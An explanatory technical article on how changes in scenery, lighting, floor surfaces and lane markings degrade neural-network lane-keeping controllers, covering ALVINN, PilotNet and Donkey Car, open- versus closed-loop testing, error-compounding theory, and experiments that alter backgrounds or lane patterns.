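# Distribution shift in neural lane-keeping controllers: how changed scenery, light, floors and lane markings affect steering, and how this is tested

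## What a lane-keeping network does and what can change around it

A lane-keeping controller steers a vehicle so that it stays in its lane. In the controllers covered here, a neural network turns each picture from a forward-facing camera into a steering command, many times a second. Engineers train the network on pictures from a limited set of places. If the vehicle then drives past other scenery, under other light, on another floor or between other lane lines, its steering can get worse, sometimes badly enough that it leaves the lane. Distribution shift is a difference between the images and situations in training and those in use.

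In May 2019 the blogger flyyufelix (2019) and two teammates took a Donkey Car, an inexpensive open-source model car with a small on-board computer, to a competition in a factory in Guiyang, China. A few days earlier it had driven well on a reduced-size track at a Hong Kong university. The factory floor was glossy, sunlight and moving shadows fell across it, and the lane lines barely stood out from the ground. The team trained the network on new driving recorded there, so the competition did not test how a network trained elsewhere would perform. Even with this training, the car failed at shadows and reflections, and sometimes only because people were moving in the background. A heatmap of the network's strongest internal activations fell almost entirely on background objects and glare. This is consistent with the failures, but such maps are suggestive at best, since a strong activation need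 not affect the steering.

In a master's thesis at the University of Tartu on helping driving networks cope with unfamiliar light, Camara (2022) trained a Donkey Car to drive a track of white gaffer tape and cardboard walls in a sealed laboratory room. The training data came from 20 laps of human driving (about 5,000 images) at an average of 19.6 lux. The car hit nothing over two laps in that light, but it hit the walls five times over two laps at 81.2 lux, which is still well below normal office lighting. Two laps per condition is a very small sample, but only the lighting changed, while the car, track and network stayed the same.

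### From camera image to steering angle

Most later work copies or adapts DAVE-2, which Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016) built at the chip company NVIDIA and described in *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*. Thirty times a second, the software takes a wide strip below the horizon from the camera frame and splits it into one plane for brightness and two for colour. The network's first layer rescales these values by a fixed rule. Five convolutional layers then slide small grids of weights across the image and record how strongly each patch matches each grid. Early layers respond to simple things such as edges, and later ones to combinations of them. The first three convolutional layers use 5-by-5 grids and move them two pixels at a time, which shrinks the picture; the last two use 3-by-3 grids. Three fully connected layers then reduce everything to a single number. The network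 has about 250,000 adjustable weights.

That number is 1/r, where r is the turning radius in metres. It passes smoothly through zero between left turns (negative) and right turns (positive), whereas r itself would be useless as a target because it is infinite when the car drives straight. A right-hand bend with a 50-metre radius gives 0.02.

Training is by behavioural cloning: the network learns to reproduce the steering that a human or an expert program gave for each recorded image. Bojarski and colleagues adjusted the weights to minimise the mean squared error,

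L(θ) = (1/N) Σ [f_θ(xᵢ) − yᵢ]²,

where xᵢ is the i-th image, yᵢ the desired steering for it, f_θ(xᵢ) the network's output with weights θ, and N the number of images. There is no term for lanes in this formula. If a notice board always stands beside the left-hand bend, a network can lower its error by responding to the board. An image feature of that sort, which predicts steering in the training data without marking the lane, is a shortcut feature.

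Varied training data makes shortcuts less reliable. By March 2016, the NVIDIA team had collected about 72 hours of driving from several US states, by day and night, in fog, rain and snow. In the network's first two layers, a picture of an unpaved road produced activations that traced the road's outline, although the training data had no labelled outlines. A picture of a forest with no road produced mostly noise.

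Cropping the image is another defence. Teti, Hahn and colleagues (2018), in *A Systematic Comparison of Deep Learning Architectures in an Autonomous Vehicle*, removed the top 110 of 240 pixel rows before training networks for a small indoor vehicle. This cuts out much of the room and keeps the track just ahead. The same crop must be used when the network drives, because a mismatch would itself be a distribution shift. Donkey Car's documentation, *Train an autopilot with Keras*, warns users to keep the same image settings on the training computer and the car.

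*Technical Report of Auriga's 1:10 Scale Autonomous Vehicle Robot* (Sabouri Dodaran, Taheri Garakani and colleagues, 2026) describes another way to keep a car in its lane. The car first finds points on the lane lines, projects them onto a bird's-eye view of the ground and fits curves through them. It then computes its distance from the centre line and its heading error, and a standard control formula converts these into steering. The lane finder is also a trained network, so changed scenery can still make it fail, but engineers can inspect the lines it found before the car steers.

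In reinforcement learning, the network learns by trying actions and adjusting itself to collect more of a numerical reward, rather than by copying an expert's steering. The reward might be for staying on the track, for example. *Learning to Drive (L2D) as a Low-Cost Benchmark for Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (2020) trains a controller this way on a physical Donkey Car, ending each attempt when the car leaves the track. The controller still maps images to steering, and its training also covers only some floors and rooms.

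### ALVINN and its successors

Neural networks have been used for lane keeping since the late 1980s, when Dean Pomerleau at Carnegie Mellon University built ALVINN, a network that steered a converted Chevrolet van. Its camera image was 30 by 32 pixels. Pomerleau reports in *ALVINN* that he trained it on 1,200 simulated road pictures with varied lighting and road positions, partly because real pictures would have to be collected again whenever the camera's orientation changed. The van then followed a 400-metre path through a wooded part of the campus at half a metre per second.

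Pomerleau also found that what the network learned depended heavily on the training pictures. Its internal units became templates for whole roads when it was trained on roads of one fixed width, while training on roads of many widths produced some units that responded to a single road edge. He considered this dependence an advantage because the network learned which image features mattered from the data instead of relying on the programmer to choose them, but it is also the main reason for the trouble with unfamiliar places.

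In Pomerleau, *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, a network trained on simulated images of roads less curved than the test road made errors at sharp bends. Pomerleau therefore switched to training on the real road, where the network learned from the live camera while a person drove at about 4 miles per hour for roughly five minutes. He trained a separate ALVINN network for each kind of road, including a dirt road, a cycle path, a suburban street and a two-lane highway. The highway network developed detectors for the yellow centre line and the white edge line, while the networks for single-lane roads relied on road edges and road-shaped areas of even brightness.

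DAVE, a radio-controlled car from a US defence research project of the early 2000s, applied convolutional networks to the same idea and drove about 20 metres between crashes in complex surroundings. NVIDIA followed it with DAVE-2, which *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (2020) calls PilotNet. On a typical drive in New Jersey, it steered about 98% of the time, not counting lane changes and turns between roads, and it covered 10 miles of a divided highway without a human taking over. This one network was meant to handle many roads and weather conditions, but a single percentage for a typical drive doesn't measure how far outside its training data it could work.

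### Two kinds of distribution shift

A camera image x depends on where the vehicle is relative to the lane (g) and how the scene looks (a), so x = h(g, a). For lane keeping with a fixed vehicle and camera, the correct steering depends only on g.

In an appearance shift, the background, light, floor or markings look different while the correct steering stays the same. For example, *Sim-To-Real Transfer for Miniature Autonomous Car Racing* (2020) uses simulated training and test tracks with the same shape, but the test track has different lighting and textures, and photographs of a real test site as its background.

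A feedback-induced shift is a change in g that the controller causes when its errors carry the car to positions absent from the training data. Pomerleau had already recognised why behavioural cloning is prone to this: a good driver stays near the centre of the road, so the recordings contain no examples of returning to it. He shifted each image sideways in software, in steps of 0.25 metres, and corrected the steering label to match. Bojarski and colleagues did something similar with two side cameras and warped images, labelled with steering that would return the car to its proper position within two seconds. An appearance shift can cause a feedback-induced shift, because a small steering error moves the car and so changes the next image. Teti, Hahn and colleagues (2021), in *A controlled investigation of behaviorally-cloned deep neural network behaviors*, call this build-up compounding covariate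 shift.

### Background, light, floor and markings

Background is everything in the frame other than the lane and its markings, such as walls, furniture, trees and spectators. It can change without altering the pixels that show the lane. In principle, it is the easiest visual factor to remove by cropping, but in a sharp bend the lane may extend into the part of the image that would be cropped. *DeepRacer* (2019), a study of a small car trained by reinforcement learning, deals with distractions by putting barriers around the track, and compares runs with and without them.

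Lighting also changes the lane pixels. A dimmer lamp lowers all pixel values together, and software can largely undo this by rescaling each frame to a standard average and spread. Teti and colleagues normalised every frame and recorded half their training data with only a third of the room's lights on. Shadows and glare are harder to correct because they add edges that look like markings or wipe out a stretch of real marking, which uniform rescaling cannot restore. The lane has not moved, but the image may no longer contain enough information to locate it.

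Changing the floor or road surface changes colour, texture and gloss over a large part of the frame. This alters the contrast between ground and line, and can even reverse it. ALVINN had a dedicated unit to indicate whether the road was lighter or darker than its surroundings, because a network trained only on light roads may mistake another region for the road. The effect of lighting also depends on the floor. In *Dynamic-Weighted Simplex Strategy for Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems* (2019), the tracks were printed tarpaulins, and reflections from brighter lamps made a lane-detection algorithm fail, so the experimenters kept the light controlled. The same lamps might not have caused a failure on matt carpet.

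Marking style covers the colour, width, pattern and condition of the lines, such as white tape or yellow paint, solid or dashed, fresh or worn. Changing it alters few pixels, but they are the ones that matter most for steering. The change counts as an appearance shift only if the lane stays in the same place. If new lines enclose a different lane, the correct steering changes too. In the extreme case, there are no lane lines at all. *See Less, Drive Better* (2026) includes a full-size car in a dim underground garage without clear lanes, where the floor lines marked parking bays and ran across the direction of travel.

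### What tends to change along with the scenery

Moving a car to another room often changes more than the scenery. If the camera tilts by a few degrees, every point of the lane appears elsewhere in the image, and the mapping from image to steering that the network learned is wrong even in the old room. Teti and colleagues mention a full-size car, built by another group, that drove poorly on its test track until its engineers corrected for the camera's calibration.

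Speed matters because steering commands take effect after a delay. If the delay is a tenth of a second, a car travels 10 centimetres in that time at 1 metre per second and 30 centimetres at 3 metres per second, on a track that may be only 70 centimetres wide. *Combating the effects of speed and delays in end-to-end self-driving* (2023) studies this problem on a Donkey Car that has no wheel sensor to hold its speed constant, so a fresher battery or a slicker floor could change the speed unnoticed.

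A change in grip is the confounder most easily mistaken for a change in what the camera sees. *Learning predictive representations in autonomous driving to improve deep reinforcement learning* (2020) used lanes on two carpets with different friction, and tested on the carpet that made up only about 20% of the training data. Poor driving on that carpet could come from its appearance or its friction. The steering mechanism can change too. In *Adaptive Control in Autonomous Driving via Real-Time Recurrent RL* (2026), researchers let a line-tracking robot drive about three laps and then offset its steering by 0.1 radians, nearly 6 degrees. Performance dropped even though the scene had not changed, then recovered as the network kept learning.

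Studies that change several conditions at once can show that a controller is fragile but not which change made it fail. In the 2018 comparison by Teti and colleagues, the best network completed 100% of its laps under training conditions and 55% after the experimenters had rearranged the surroundings and the track and put unfamiliar objects on it. The results don't show how much each change contributed to the 45-point drop. *Fail2Drive* (2026), a benchmark in the driving simulator CARLA, avoids this problem by pairing each altered route with an unaltered one at the same location.

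### How tests measure lane keeping

An open-loop test compares the network's outputs with recorded steering on fixed images, without letting it drive. In a closed-loop test the network drives, so each command changes the next image. Open-loop tests are easy to run and repeatable, but they miss the distribution shift caused by the network's own steering. Codevilla (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, found that a network with very low prediction error can drive terribly and one with a fairly high error can drive well. Two of Camara's networks also drove differently despite similar steering errors on validation images, 0.246 and 0.227 on a scale from −1 to 1. Over two laps in the brighter room, the first hit the walls five times and the second, which had also trained on deliberately distorted copies of the images, never hit them.

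DAVE-2's makers built a closed-loop test out of recorded video. Their simulator showed the network a frame, worked out where its command would have taken the car, warped the next frame to match that position, and repeated. When the virtual car was more than one metre off centre, the simulator put it back and counted an intervention, at an assumed cost of six seconds:

autonomy = (1 − interventions × 6 / elapsed seconds) × 100%.

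Ten interventions in 600 seconds give 90%. The score depends on the one-metre limit and the six-second charge as well as on the driving.

Cross-track error is the vehicle's sideways distance from the line it should follow, usually reported as an average or a maximum over a run. It detects weaving even when the car never crashes. *Mind the Gap!* (2021) calls it lateral deviation and uses it alongside the steering angle to compare driving in simulation and on a physical track. Success rate is the share of runs finished without failure, and route completion is the share of the route covered before failure. A car that leaves the track 15 metres into a 17-metre lap has a success rate of zero and a route completion of 88%. Studies define failure differently, for example as touching a wall, leaving the track or needing a person to step in, so their percentages are rarely directly comparable. It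 is safer to compare results within one study, between in-distribution conditions, which match the training data, and out-of-distribution conditions, which do not.

Much of the evidence comes from four platforms. The Udacity simulator is a game-like program, made for an online course, in which a virtual car with three cameras drives around closed tracks. Donkey Car, the model-car kit described above, includes software for recording, training and driving, and has its own simulator. Duckietown has small wheeled robots, a miniature town with taped lanes, and a matching simulator. VISTA, from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, re-renders video from real roads to show the view from wherever the simulated car has steered.

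## How an unfamiliar image becomes a lane departure

A car leaves its lane when steering errors move it too far sideways. An unfamiliar image can cause such errors by changing the network's output. Feedback from the car's own movement can then make a small error much worse or cancel most of it.

### Why low training error doesn't carry over

In Codevilla's experiments in the CARLA simulator, one network trained on 25 hours of driving had a mean squared steering error of 0.0007 in its training town. In a second town, in weather absent from the training data, the error was 0.0166, about 24 times as high. The share of trips the network completed fell from 76% to 4%. The streets changed along with the weather, and the trips included traffic, so the change in appearance alone doesn't explain the drop.

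Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a limit on the error in a new place. Their theorem covers yes-or-no decisions, so imagine a network that only chooses between steering left and steering right. Let S be the training room, T the new room and h the trained network. Leaving aside a term for the limited number of images, the limit is

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ.

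ε_S(h) is the share of training-room images on which the network steers the wrong way, and ε_T(h) is the same share for images from the new room.

The distance d(S, T) measures how much the two rooms can differ for networks of this design. Any two such networks, whatever their weights, disagree at some rate in each room. The distance is twice the largest gap between the two rooms' rates that any pair of networks can produce, so it ranges from 0 to 2.

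The last term, λ, is the lowest total error over both rooms that a single network of this design could achieve. In an appearance shift, λ should be small, since a network that steers by the lane lines could do well in both rooms. It is large if glare hides the lines in one room, or if a strip of tape marks the left edge of the lane in one room and the right edge in the other.

The limit is far too loose to predict a failure. Suppose the training room has a red carpet and the new room a blue one. Two large networks can agree on every red picture and disagree on every blue one, so d is 2 and the theorem guarantees only that the error is at most 100%. d is 2 even if the trained network ignores carpet colour, because d depends on what networks of that design could do. A tester can estimate a closely related distance by training a classifier to tell pictures of the two rooms apart. If it gets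 5% wrong in each room, the distance is 2 × (1 − 0.10) = 1.8, which puts the limit at 90% before adding the other terms.

The term for limited data raises the limit further. It is 4√[(2D log(2m) + log(2/p))/m], where m is the number of images from each room, p is the accepted chance that the limit fails, and D is the VC dimension, a measure of how many different patterns a type of network can fit. If D is set to 250,000, the number of weights in DAVE-2, the term is about 11 for a million images per room, and that value of D is probably an underestimate. Lowering the term to 0.1 would take roughly 20 billion images per room, or 20 years of video at 30 frames a second.

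### How a wall or kerb gets into the steering

Suppose a dark kerb runs beside the lane in every training image, so that its position predicts the correct steering as well as the lane line does. Call the correct steering y. The line gives the network a signal a₁y and the kerb a signal a₂y, where a₁ and a₂ are larger for bigger, higher-contrast objects. The simplest possible network multiplies each signal by a weight and adds the results:

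f = w₁a₁y + w₂a₂y.

The network's training error is zero whenever w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ = 1, so a network that follows the line and one that follows the kerb can fit the training data equally well. Testing on held-out images from the same road can't distinguish them either, because the kerb is in those images too.

The training method determines which of them results. Gradient descent repeatedly adjusts each weight in the direction that lowers the error, with larger adjustments for stronger signals. If the weights start at zero, the kerb ends up supplying a share a₂²/(a₁² + a₂²) of the steering, which is 85% if its signal is 2.4 times as strong as the line's.

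On a road without the kerb, this network would respond to the car's lane position with only 15% of its usual strength. If the kerb is further out, the network would respond with full strength but add a constant bias to the steering. For a kerb displacement that corresponds to 0.1 radians of steering, the bias would be 0.085 radians. Real networks are nonlinear and start from random weights, so the exact shares are only illustrative.

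*Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?* (2021), by Haq and colleagues, offers a hint of this in three networks trained on real road footage. Autumn and Chauffeur use cropped images, while Komanda uses the whole frame. The researchers looked for scene properties that predicted whether open-loop and closed-loop tests would agree. These were weather and buildings for Komanda, and mostly properties of the road for the other two. The evidence is weak because the two rules found for Komanda held in only 59% and 67% of cases, and a link between buildings and test agreement doesn't prove that Komanda steered by the buildings. Experiments that change only the background test this more directly.

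### When driving multiplies mistakes

Open-loop and closed-loop tests can disagree, and the first reason *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives is that only a closed-loop test scores a network on situations its own driving led to. In 2010, Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell worked out how bad the consequences of reaching such situations can be for behavioural cloning.

Suppose a drive has T steps, each with a penalty between 0 and 1, for example 1 if the car is outside its lane. Suppose also that, on images from the expert's driving, the network chooses a different action from the expert with average probability ε. Ross and Bagnell proved that the network's expected total penalty then exceeds the expert's by at most T²ε.

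T is squared because the car might make its first mistake at any of T steps, with a probability of about ε at each. That mistake may take the car somewhere absent from the training data, where it could fail at every remaining step, up to a maximum of T. At 30 frames a second, a ten-second drive has 300 steps. If ε is 1 in 1,000, the limit is 90 steps outside the lane, compared with 0.3 if each mistake put the car outside the lane for only one step. For drives longer than about 33 seconds, T²ε is greater than T, the total number of steps, so the limit excludes no possible outcome.

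This is a worst case, in which the car never recovers from its first mistake. The proof also treats every action as either right or wrong, so a steering error of a tenth of a degree counts as much as an error of full lock. Most importantly for unfamiliar places, ε has to be measured on expert driving in the place where the network will drive, so a value measured on the old floor doesn't give a limit for a new one.

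In 2011, Ross, Bagnell and Geoffrey Gordon published a training method called DAgger (dataset aggregation). The network drives, and an expert gives the correct steering for every image it encounters. These labelled images are added to the training set, the network is retrained, and the cycle repeats. After enough rounds, the excess cost is at most about uTε, where ε is the error on images that the network itself reaches and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert drives from then on.

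If the expert can always keep the damage from a mistake to 10 steps, u is 10, and the same ε gives a limit of 3 steps outside the lane over the ten-second drive instead of 90. If one mistake can ruin the rest of the drive, u is close to T, and the limit again grows roughly with the square of T. Pomerleau's shifted images and DAVE-2's side cameras serve a similar purpose, but the experimenters choose the off-centre positions instead of the network. None of these methods adds images from rooms where nobody has recorded any.

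### When steering absorbs them

Lane keeping usually tolerates more error than the worst case suggests. If a car drifts left, the lane moves to the right in the image, and a working network steers right. A small model shows how much error this feedback can correct.

Let e be the car's distance to the left of the lane centre, ψ its angle to the lane and δ the angle of its front wheels, all positive to the left. The car has speed v and wheelbase L, the distance between its axles. The lane's curvature κ is 1 divided by the bend's radius. For small angles, with a prime marking a rate of change,

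e′ = vψ

ψ′ = (v/L)δ − vκ

δ = −k₁e − k₂ψ + b.

The last line models the network as steering back by k₁ radians for every metre off centre and k₂ radians for every radian of heading error. The constant b is a bias, such as the one from the displaced kerb.

Once the car settles, e and ψ stop changing. The first equation then gives ψ = 0 and the second gives δ = Lκ. Substituting both into the third gives the steady offset:

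e = (b − Lκ)/k₁.

A car 1.8 metres wide, centred in a 3.5-metre lane, has 0.85 metres of room on each side. With L = 2.7 metres and k₁ = 0.1 radians per metre, a bias of 0.02 radians, just over one degree, shifts the car 0.2 metres off centre on a straight road. A bias of 0.085 radians, almost five degrees, would bring it to the line. Without correction, the smaller bias would carry a car travelling at 10 metres per second to the line in about 1.5 seconds.

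A bend can push the car out of its lane even when the network has no bias. With a 200-metre radius, Lκ is 0.0135 radians and the car runs 0.135 metres wide. If an unfamiliar floor cuts the network's response to 15% of normal, k₁ falls to 0.015 and the offset grows to 0.9 metres, just over the line. A network trained on bends would also steer for the curve ahead, which this model leaves out. Adding that term, also cut to 15%, reduces the offset to 0.765 metres, just inside the line.

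A weaker response also makes the car weave. If r is the share of the normal response that remains, the damping ratio, which measures how quickly a swing dies out, is

ζ = (k₂/2) × √[r/(k₁L)].

The damping ratio ζ is therefore proportional to the square root of the response. With k₂ = 0.73, ζ is 0.70 at full response and 0.27 at 15%. A car that starts off centre but parallel to the lane overshoots the centre by about 5% of its starting offset at full response, and by 41% at 15%. Speed cancels out of this formula, but it would matter in a real car, where steering takes effect after a delay.

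The timing of errors matters as much as their size. Suppose two networks steer a car on a straight road at 10 metres per second. One has a constant error of 0.085 radians, and the other's error flips between +0.085 and −0.085 radians at every frame, 30 times a second. Both have a mean squared error of 0.0072. The constant error takes the car to the lane line, but the flipping error moves it by less than a millimetre because the car barely has time to respond before the error reverses. A slower, smooth error with the same peak that repeats every 3.3 seconds, the car's natural weaving period at this speed, swings the car about 0.6 metres each way.

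Codevilla similarly distinguishes random noise, which may cause only slight oscillation, from a prolonged bias to one side, which "inevitably leads to a crash". In this model, the bias causes a crash only if it is large compared with k₁.

### Do open-loop errors predict driving?

If errors can either build up or cancel, their average on recorded images should predict driving performance poorly. Codevilla tested this with 45 networks that differed in training data, depth and training procedure. On images from the expert's forward camera, the absolute correlation between mean squared steering error and success rate was only 0.39. It rose to 0.54 when the recordings included deliberate steering disturbances, and to 0.77 when they also included images from two side cameras. Those extra images test whether a network can recover, which ordinary open-loop tests cannot measure (*Post-Training in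 End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, 2026). The correlations cover only the half of the networks with the lower open-loop error, and narrowing the range usually weakens a correlation.

Changing the formula also improved the correlation. The average absolute error correlated at 0.61. A score based only on whether the network chose left, straight or right reached 0.65, and one that counts errors large relative to the correct steering reached 0.64. Contrary to the simple theory, adding up errors over successive frames didn't improve the correlation, even though this should expose a lasting bias. This may be because many crashes came from brief mistakes. One network drove well on straight roads but crashed on every trip, typically by turning at the wrong time or in the wrong direction, although its average error was close to that of a network that completed most trips.

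Haq and colleagues compared open-loop and closed-loop tests of lane keeping in *Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks* (2019), and then with more networks and scenes in *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?* In the open-loop test, the network predicted steering for images recorded while the simulator's autopilot drove, and passed if its average error was below 2.5 degrees. In the closed-loop test, the network drove, and passed if it stayed within about a metre of the lane centre. In the first study, which used 50 scenes, the two tests gave different results in 44% of scenes for the network Autumn and 34% for Chauffeur. In the second, which used 90 scenes, the results differed in 45.5% for Autumn, 63.3% for Chauffeur and 60.0% for Komanda, and the rank correlations between steering error and distance from the lane centre were all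 below 0.5. In 150 of the second study's 152 disagreements, the network passed the open-loop test but failed the closed-loop test.

In one scene the open-loop steering error was below one degree on every frame, yet the car ended up more than 1.5 metres off centre when the network drove. Haq and colleagues attribute this to small errors accumulating. With the gains in the worked example, however, a constant one-degree error would move the car only 0.17 metres off centre. Either this network corrected its position much more weakly than the controller in that example, or it made larger errors once it had left the autopilot's path, where the open-loop test had no images.

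The pass marks also affect these percentages. Haq and colleagues chose a threshold of 2.5 degrees because they calculated that such an error moves a car about one metre sideways in 2.7 seconds at 30 kilometres per hour. That is correct if the car is pointing 2.5 degrees off course, but holding the front wheels 2.5 degrees off would move the example car about four metres. They report that halving the threshold didn't change their conclusion. A bigger problem is that the networks, which were trained on real footage, failed 80% to 84% of their simulated drives, so almost any pass in the open-loop test counts as a disagreement with the simulation.

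Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2023), in *Model vs system level testing of autonomous driving systems*, disputed the finding, arguing that the autopilot and the network followed different paths and so saw different images, and that averaging over a whole drive hides large errors just before a failure. They repeated the comparison with a Donkey Car and its simulator, using only the three seconds before each failure. They took the correct steering for each image from the most similar training image. The results of the two kinds of test then largely agreed, and in most failing runs the errors visibly built up.

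Stocco and colleagues measured errors on images that the network had reached by driving, and they had to know when it failed in order to pick the right three seconds. Their method is therefore good for diagnosing a failure that has already happened, but it doesn't show that the ordinary open-loop test can predict one. Haq and colleagues' result is about predicting failures from someone else's driving. The two findings are compatible if the large errors appear mainly after the car has left the expert's path.

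In *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025) re-examined Codevilla's measures with 82 network variants on longer CARLA routes. They compared the measures with a driving score, which multiplies route completion by penalties for collisions and other violations. The left-straight-right measure correlated with this score at only 0.22 and the relative-error measure at 0.56. Giving more weight to images on which the network was uncertain produced a correlation of 0.69. To calculate the weights, they ran each image through the network several times with random parts switched off and measured the spread of the outputs. Measuring the spread across several separately trained networks instead raised the correlation to 0.80. Many of the 82 variants are the same network at different stages of training or with parts switched off, so they provide less evidence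 than 82 independent networks would. On a small physical car driven over longer outdoor routes, the plain average error in steering and speed correlated better with the driving score than the uncertainty-weighted error.

Some newer open-loop scores predict closed-loop driving much better. In *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared published results for systems that plan a path through traffic. Across seven systems, the rank correlation between path error and closed-loop score was −0.36. A negative correlation is expected, since lower error should mean better driving, but with only seven systems, one this weak could be due to chance. Across eight systems, a score that combines collisions, staying on the road, progress and comfort reached 0.90. Progress alone reached 0.83, partly because the closed-loop test penalises slow driving, which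 matters little for a controller that only steers. Wang and colleagues also cite work by Waymo, the driverless-car company, in which open-loop error and closed-loop failures followed a regular curve within one family of networks but not across different designs. Open-loop error may therefore be more useful for comparing versions of one controller than for choosing between unrelated ones.

### What a tester can calculate

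Still images may be more useful for estimating the steering model's parameters than for computing an average error. On a straight stretch of the training floor, a tester can park the car parallel to the lane at 0.3 metres right of centre, at the centre, and 0.3 metres left of centre. A network with k₁ = 0.1 and no bias gives 0.03, 0 and −0.03 radians. If it gives 0.035, 0.02 and 0.005 on a new floor, the slope has halved, so k₁ is 0.05, and the output at the centre shows a bias of 0.02. The predicted offset is 0.02/0.05 = 0.4 metres, although an open-loop test on the centre line would show only a 0.02-radian error. Turning the parked car a few degrees each way would give k₂ and therefore the damping.

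This calculation assumes that the bias and response stay the same along the road. A patch of glare might change both for only two metres, and a network may respond differently at 0.8 metres off centre than at 0.3. The theory doesn't give b or r from a description of a new floor or lamp, so a tester has to measure them on that floor or under that lamp.

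## Experiments that change only the background or the lane lines

To find out which part of the picture affects the steering, researchers alter one part of the scene, keep the rest the same and see how the steering changes. Measuring the bias and response on a new floor may not show which part changed them.

### Shifting parts of the image in PilotNet

In *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning Steers*, Bojarski, Choromanski and colleagues (2017) looked for the parts of a road image that control PilotNet's steering. They began with a saliency map, which highlights the pixels likely to matter most to a network's output.

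Each convolutional layer produces one feature map per grid of weights, and the method averages these into a single map for the layer. It enlarges the last layer's map to the size of the one before, multiplies the two point by point, and repeats this back through the layers until the map is the size of the camera image. A pixel is bright only if activations around it were strong in every layer. In the published examples, lane lines, the bottoms of cars and the grass at the edge of a road are bright, as are parked cars on a street without markings, but a crosswalk line running across the road is dark.

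To check that these pixels controlled the steering, the researchers took all the pixels above a brightness threshold, added a 30-pixel margin around them and slid this salient region sideways while everything else stayed in place. They then slid only the rest of the picture, and finally the whole picture. They recorded the median change in the network's output, 1/r, over 200 images. Moving the salient region changed the steering in proportion to the shift, and by nearly as much as moving the whole picture. Moving the rest had a much smaller effect, but the results appear only as curves on a graph, so there is no exact figure for the difference.

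This is good evidence that PilotNet got most of its information about the car's position from the salient region, but that region included things outside the lane, such as parked cars, grass and bushes. The margin also makes the region large. PilotNet's input is only 66 pixels high and 200 wide, so if the margin applies at that scale, one upright line takes up a band about 60 pixels wide, and much of the roadside counts as salient. The experiment also moved familiar scenery instead of replacing it, so it doesn't show how PilotNet would steer past unfamiliar scenery.

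### New backgrounds in a racing game

In *Neuroevolution of Self-Interpretable Agents*, Tang, Nguyen and Ha (2020) replaced the scenery in CarRacing, a simple game that shows a car and a grey track on green grass from above. The program steers, accelerates and brakes. It loses 0.1 points per time step and gains 1,000 points in total for driving over every tile of the track, so a full lap in 860 steps scores 914. A run lasts at most 1,000 steps, and an average score above 900 counts as solving the game.

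Their controller passes very little of the picture on to the part that drives. It shrinks each frame to 96 by 96 pixels and cuts it into 529 overlapping patches of 7 by 7 pixels. The patches then vote on which of them matter. If X is a table with one row of 147 colour values per patch, the votes are

A = softmax[(XW_k)(XW_q)ᵀ / √147],

where W_k and W_q are small tables of learned weights that reduce each patch to four numbers. The softmax function turns each row of A into positive shares that add up to 1, so every patch hands out one vote in total. The ten patches with the most votes win, and only the coordinates of their centres go to a small network that drives the car. That network therefore receives 20 numbers per frame and no colours at all. Because picking a top ten doesn't suit gradient descent, Tang and colleagues trained the 3,667 weights with an evolutionary method, which tries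 many variants and favours the best.

They trained on the normal game and tested on three changed versions without retraining, with 100 runs for each change. The first change shifted the colours of the track and the grass by random amounts. The second put black bars down both sides of the screen, and the third placed a red blob at a fixed position ahead and to the right of the car. They also ran three other controllers for comparison. One was a world model, which drives from a compressed code learned by reconstructing game images. The other two were a network trained by a genetic algorithm and one trained by PPO, a common reinforcement learning method. The table gives average scores and standard deviations across runs.

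| Controller | Normal game | Shifted colours | Black bars | Red blob |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch selection | 914 ± 15 | 866 ± 112 | 900 ± 35 | 898 ± 53 |
| World model | 901 ± 37 | 655 ± 353 | 166 ± 137 | 446 ± 299 |
| Genetic algorithm | 859 ± 79 | 442 ± 362 | 675 ± 254 | 833 ± 135 |
| PPO | 865 ± 159 | 505 ± 464 | 615 ± 217 | 855 ± 172 |

The red blob lowered the PPO network's score by only 10 points and the genetic-algorithm network's by 26, although it halved the world model's. The paper's conclusion that the patch controller generalises well to all the changes while the others fail is therefore too harsh on the PPO and genetic-algorithm networks. Tang and colleagues suggest that the world model does worse because it has to encode everything visible in order to reconstruct the image, including details that don't help with driving. In a second game, where the program dodges fireballs,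 a new floor texture also cut the world model's score from 959 to 218, while the patch controller's went from 1,125 to 1,120.

The patch controller did badly when patches showing something other than the real lane got the most votes. Tang and colleagues drew a fake lane, slightly different in colour, beside the real one. The controller selected patches on the fake lane, and the car crossed over and drove there. When they replaced the grass with an internet video, the controller selected patches on a cat and the car stopped. They give no scores for either test. When they replaced the grass with random noise, the controller selected only patches of noise and scored −58 ± 12. If those runs lasted the full 1,000 steps, the car covered about 4% of the track.

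In the noise test, the track was still visible, and the driving network had never received any information about the colour of the grass. The steering failed because noise filled all ten places, leaving none for the track. A new background can therefore ruin the steering even if the controller never used the old one as a cue.

Tang and colleagues then trained new controllers in the noise from the start. These got around the track moderately well, with an average score of 452 when they could select 5 patches, 577 with 10 and 660 with 20. The patches they selected still fell on the noise and never on the road. According to Google Research's *Using Selective Attention in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, the controllers seem to have located the lane from how many patches fell on the left and right of the screen.

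### Three lane patterns on a simulated robot

The obvious way to test the effect of marking style is to train a controller on one kind of line and test it on another. Bing, Meschede and colleagues (2020) came close to this in *Indirect and Direct Training of Spiking Neural Networks for End-to-End Control*. They used spiking neural networks, which pass on information as brief pulses, somewhat as nerve cells do, to drive a simulated Pioneer, a small two-wheel-drive robot, around a two-lane course. The robot's event camera registers only changes in brightness at each pixel.

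The first version of the course had solid outer lines and a dashed centre line. The second had only the dashed line, and the third combined two marking patterns. A spiking network that adjusted its connections using the robot's distance from the lane centre learned all three. A conventional network trained by reinforcement learning learned the first two, but couldn't drive the third reliably after 1,186 attempts.

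Bing and colleagues trained and tested each controller on the same course, so none was tested on an unfamiliar pattern. This evidence doesn't support their claim that the spiking network adapts to unknown environments. The results instead indicate how hard each pattern is to learn. For example, the conventional network strayed further from the lane centre when the dashed line was the only marking, probably because only a few pixels of it were visible on some bends.

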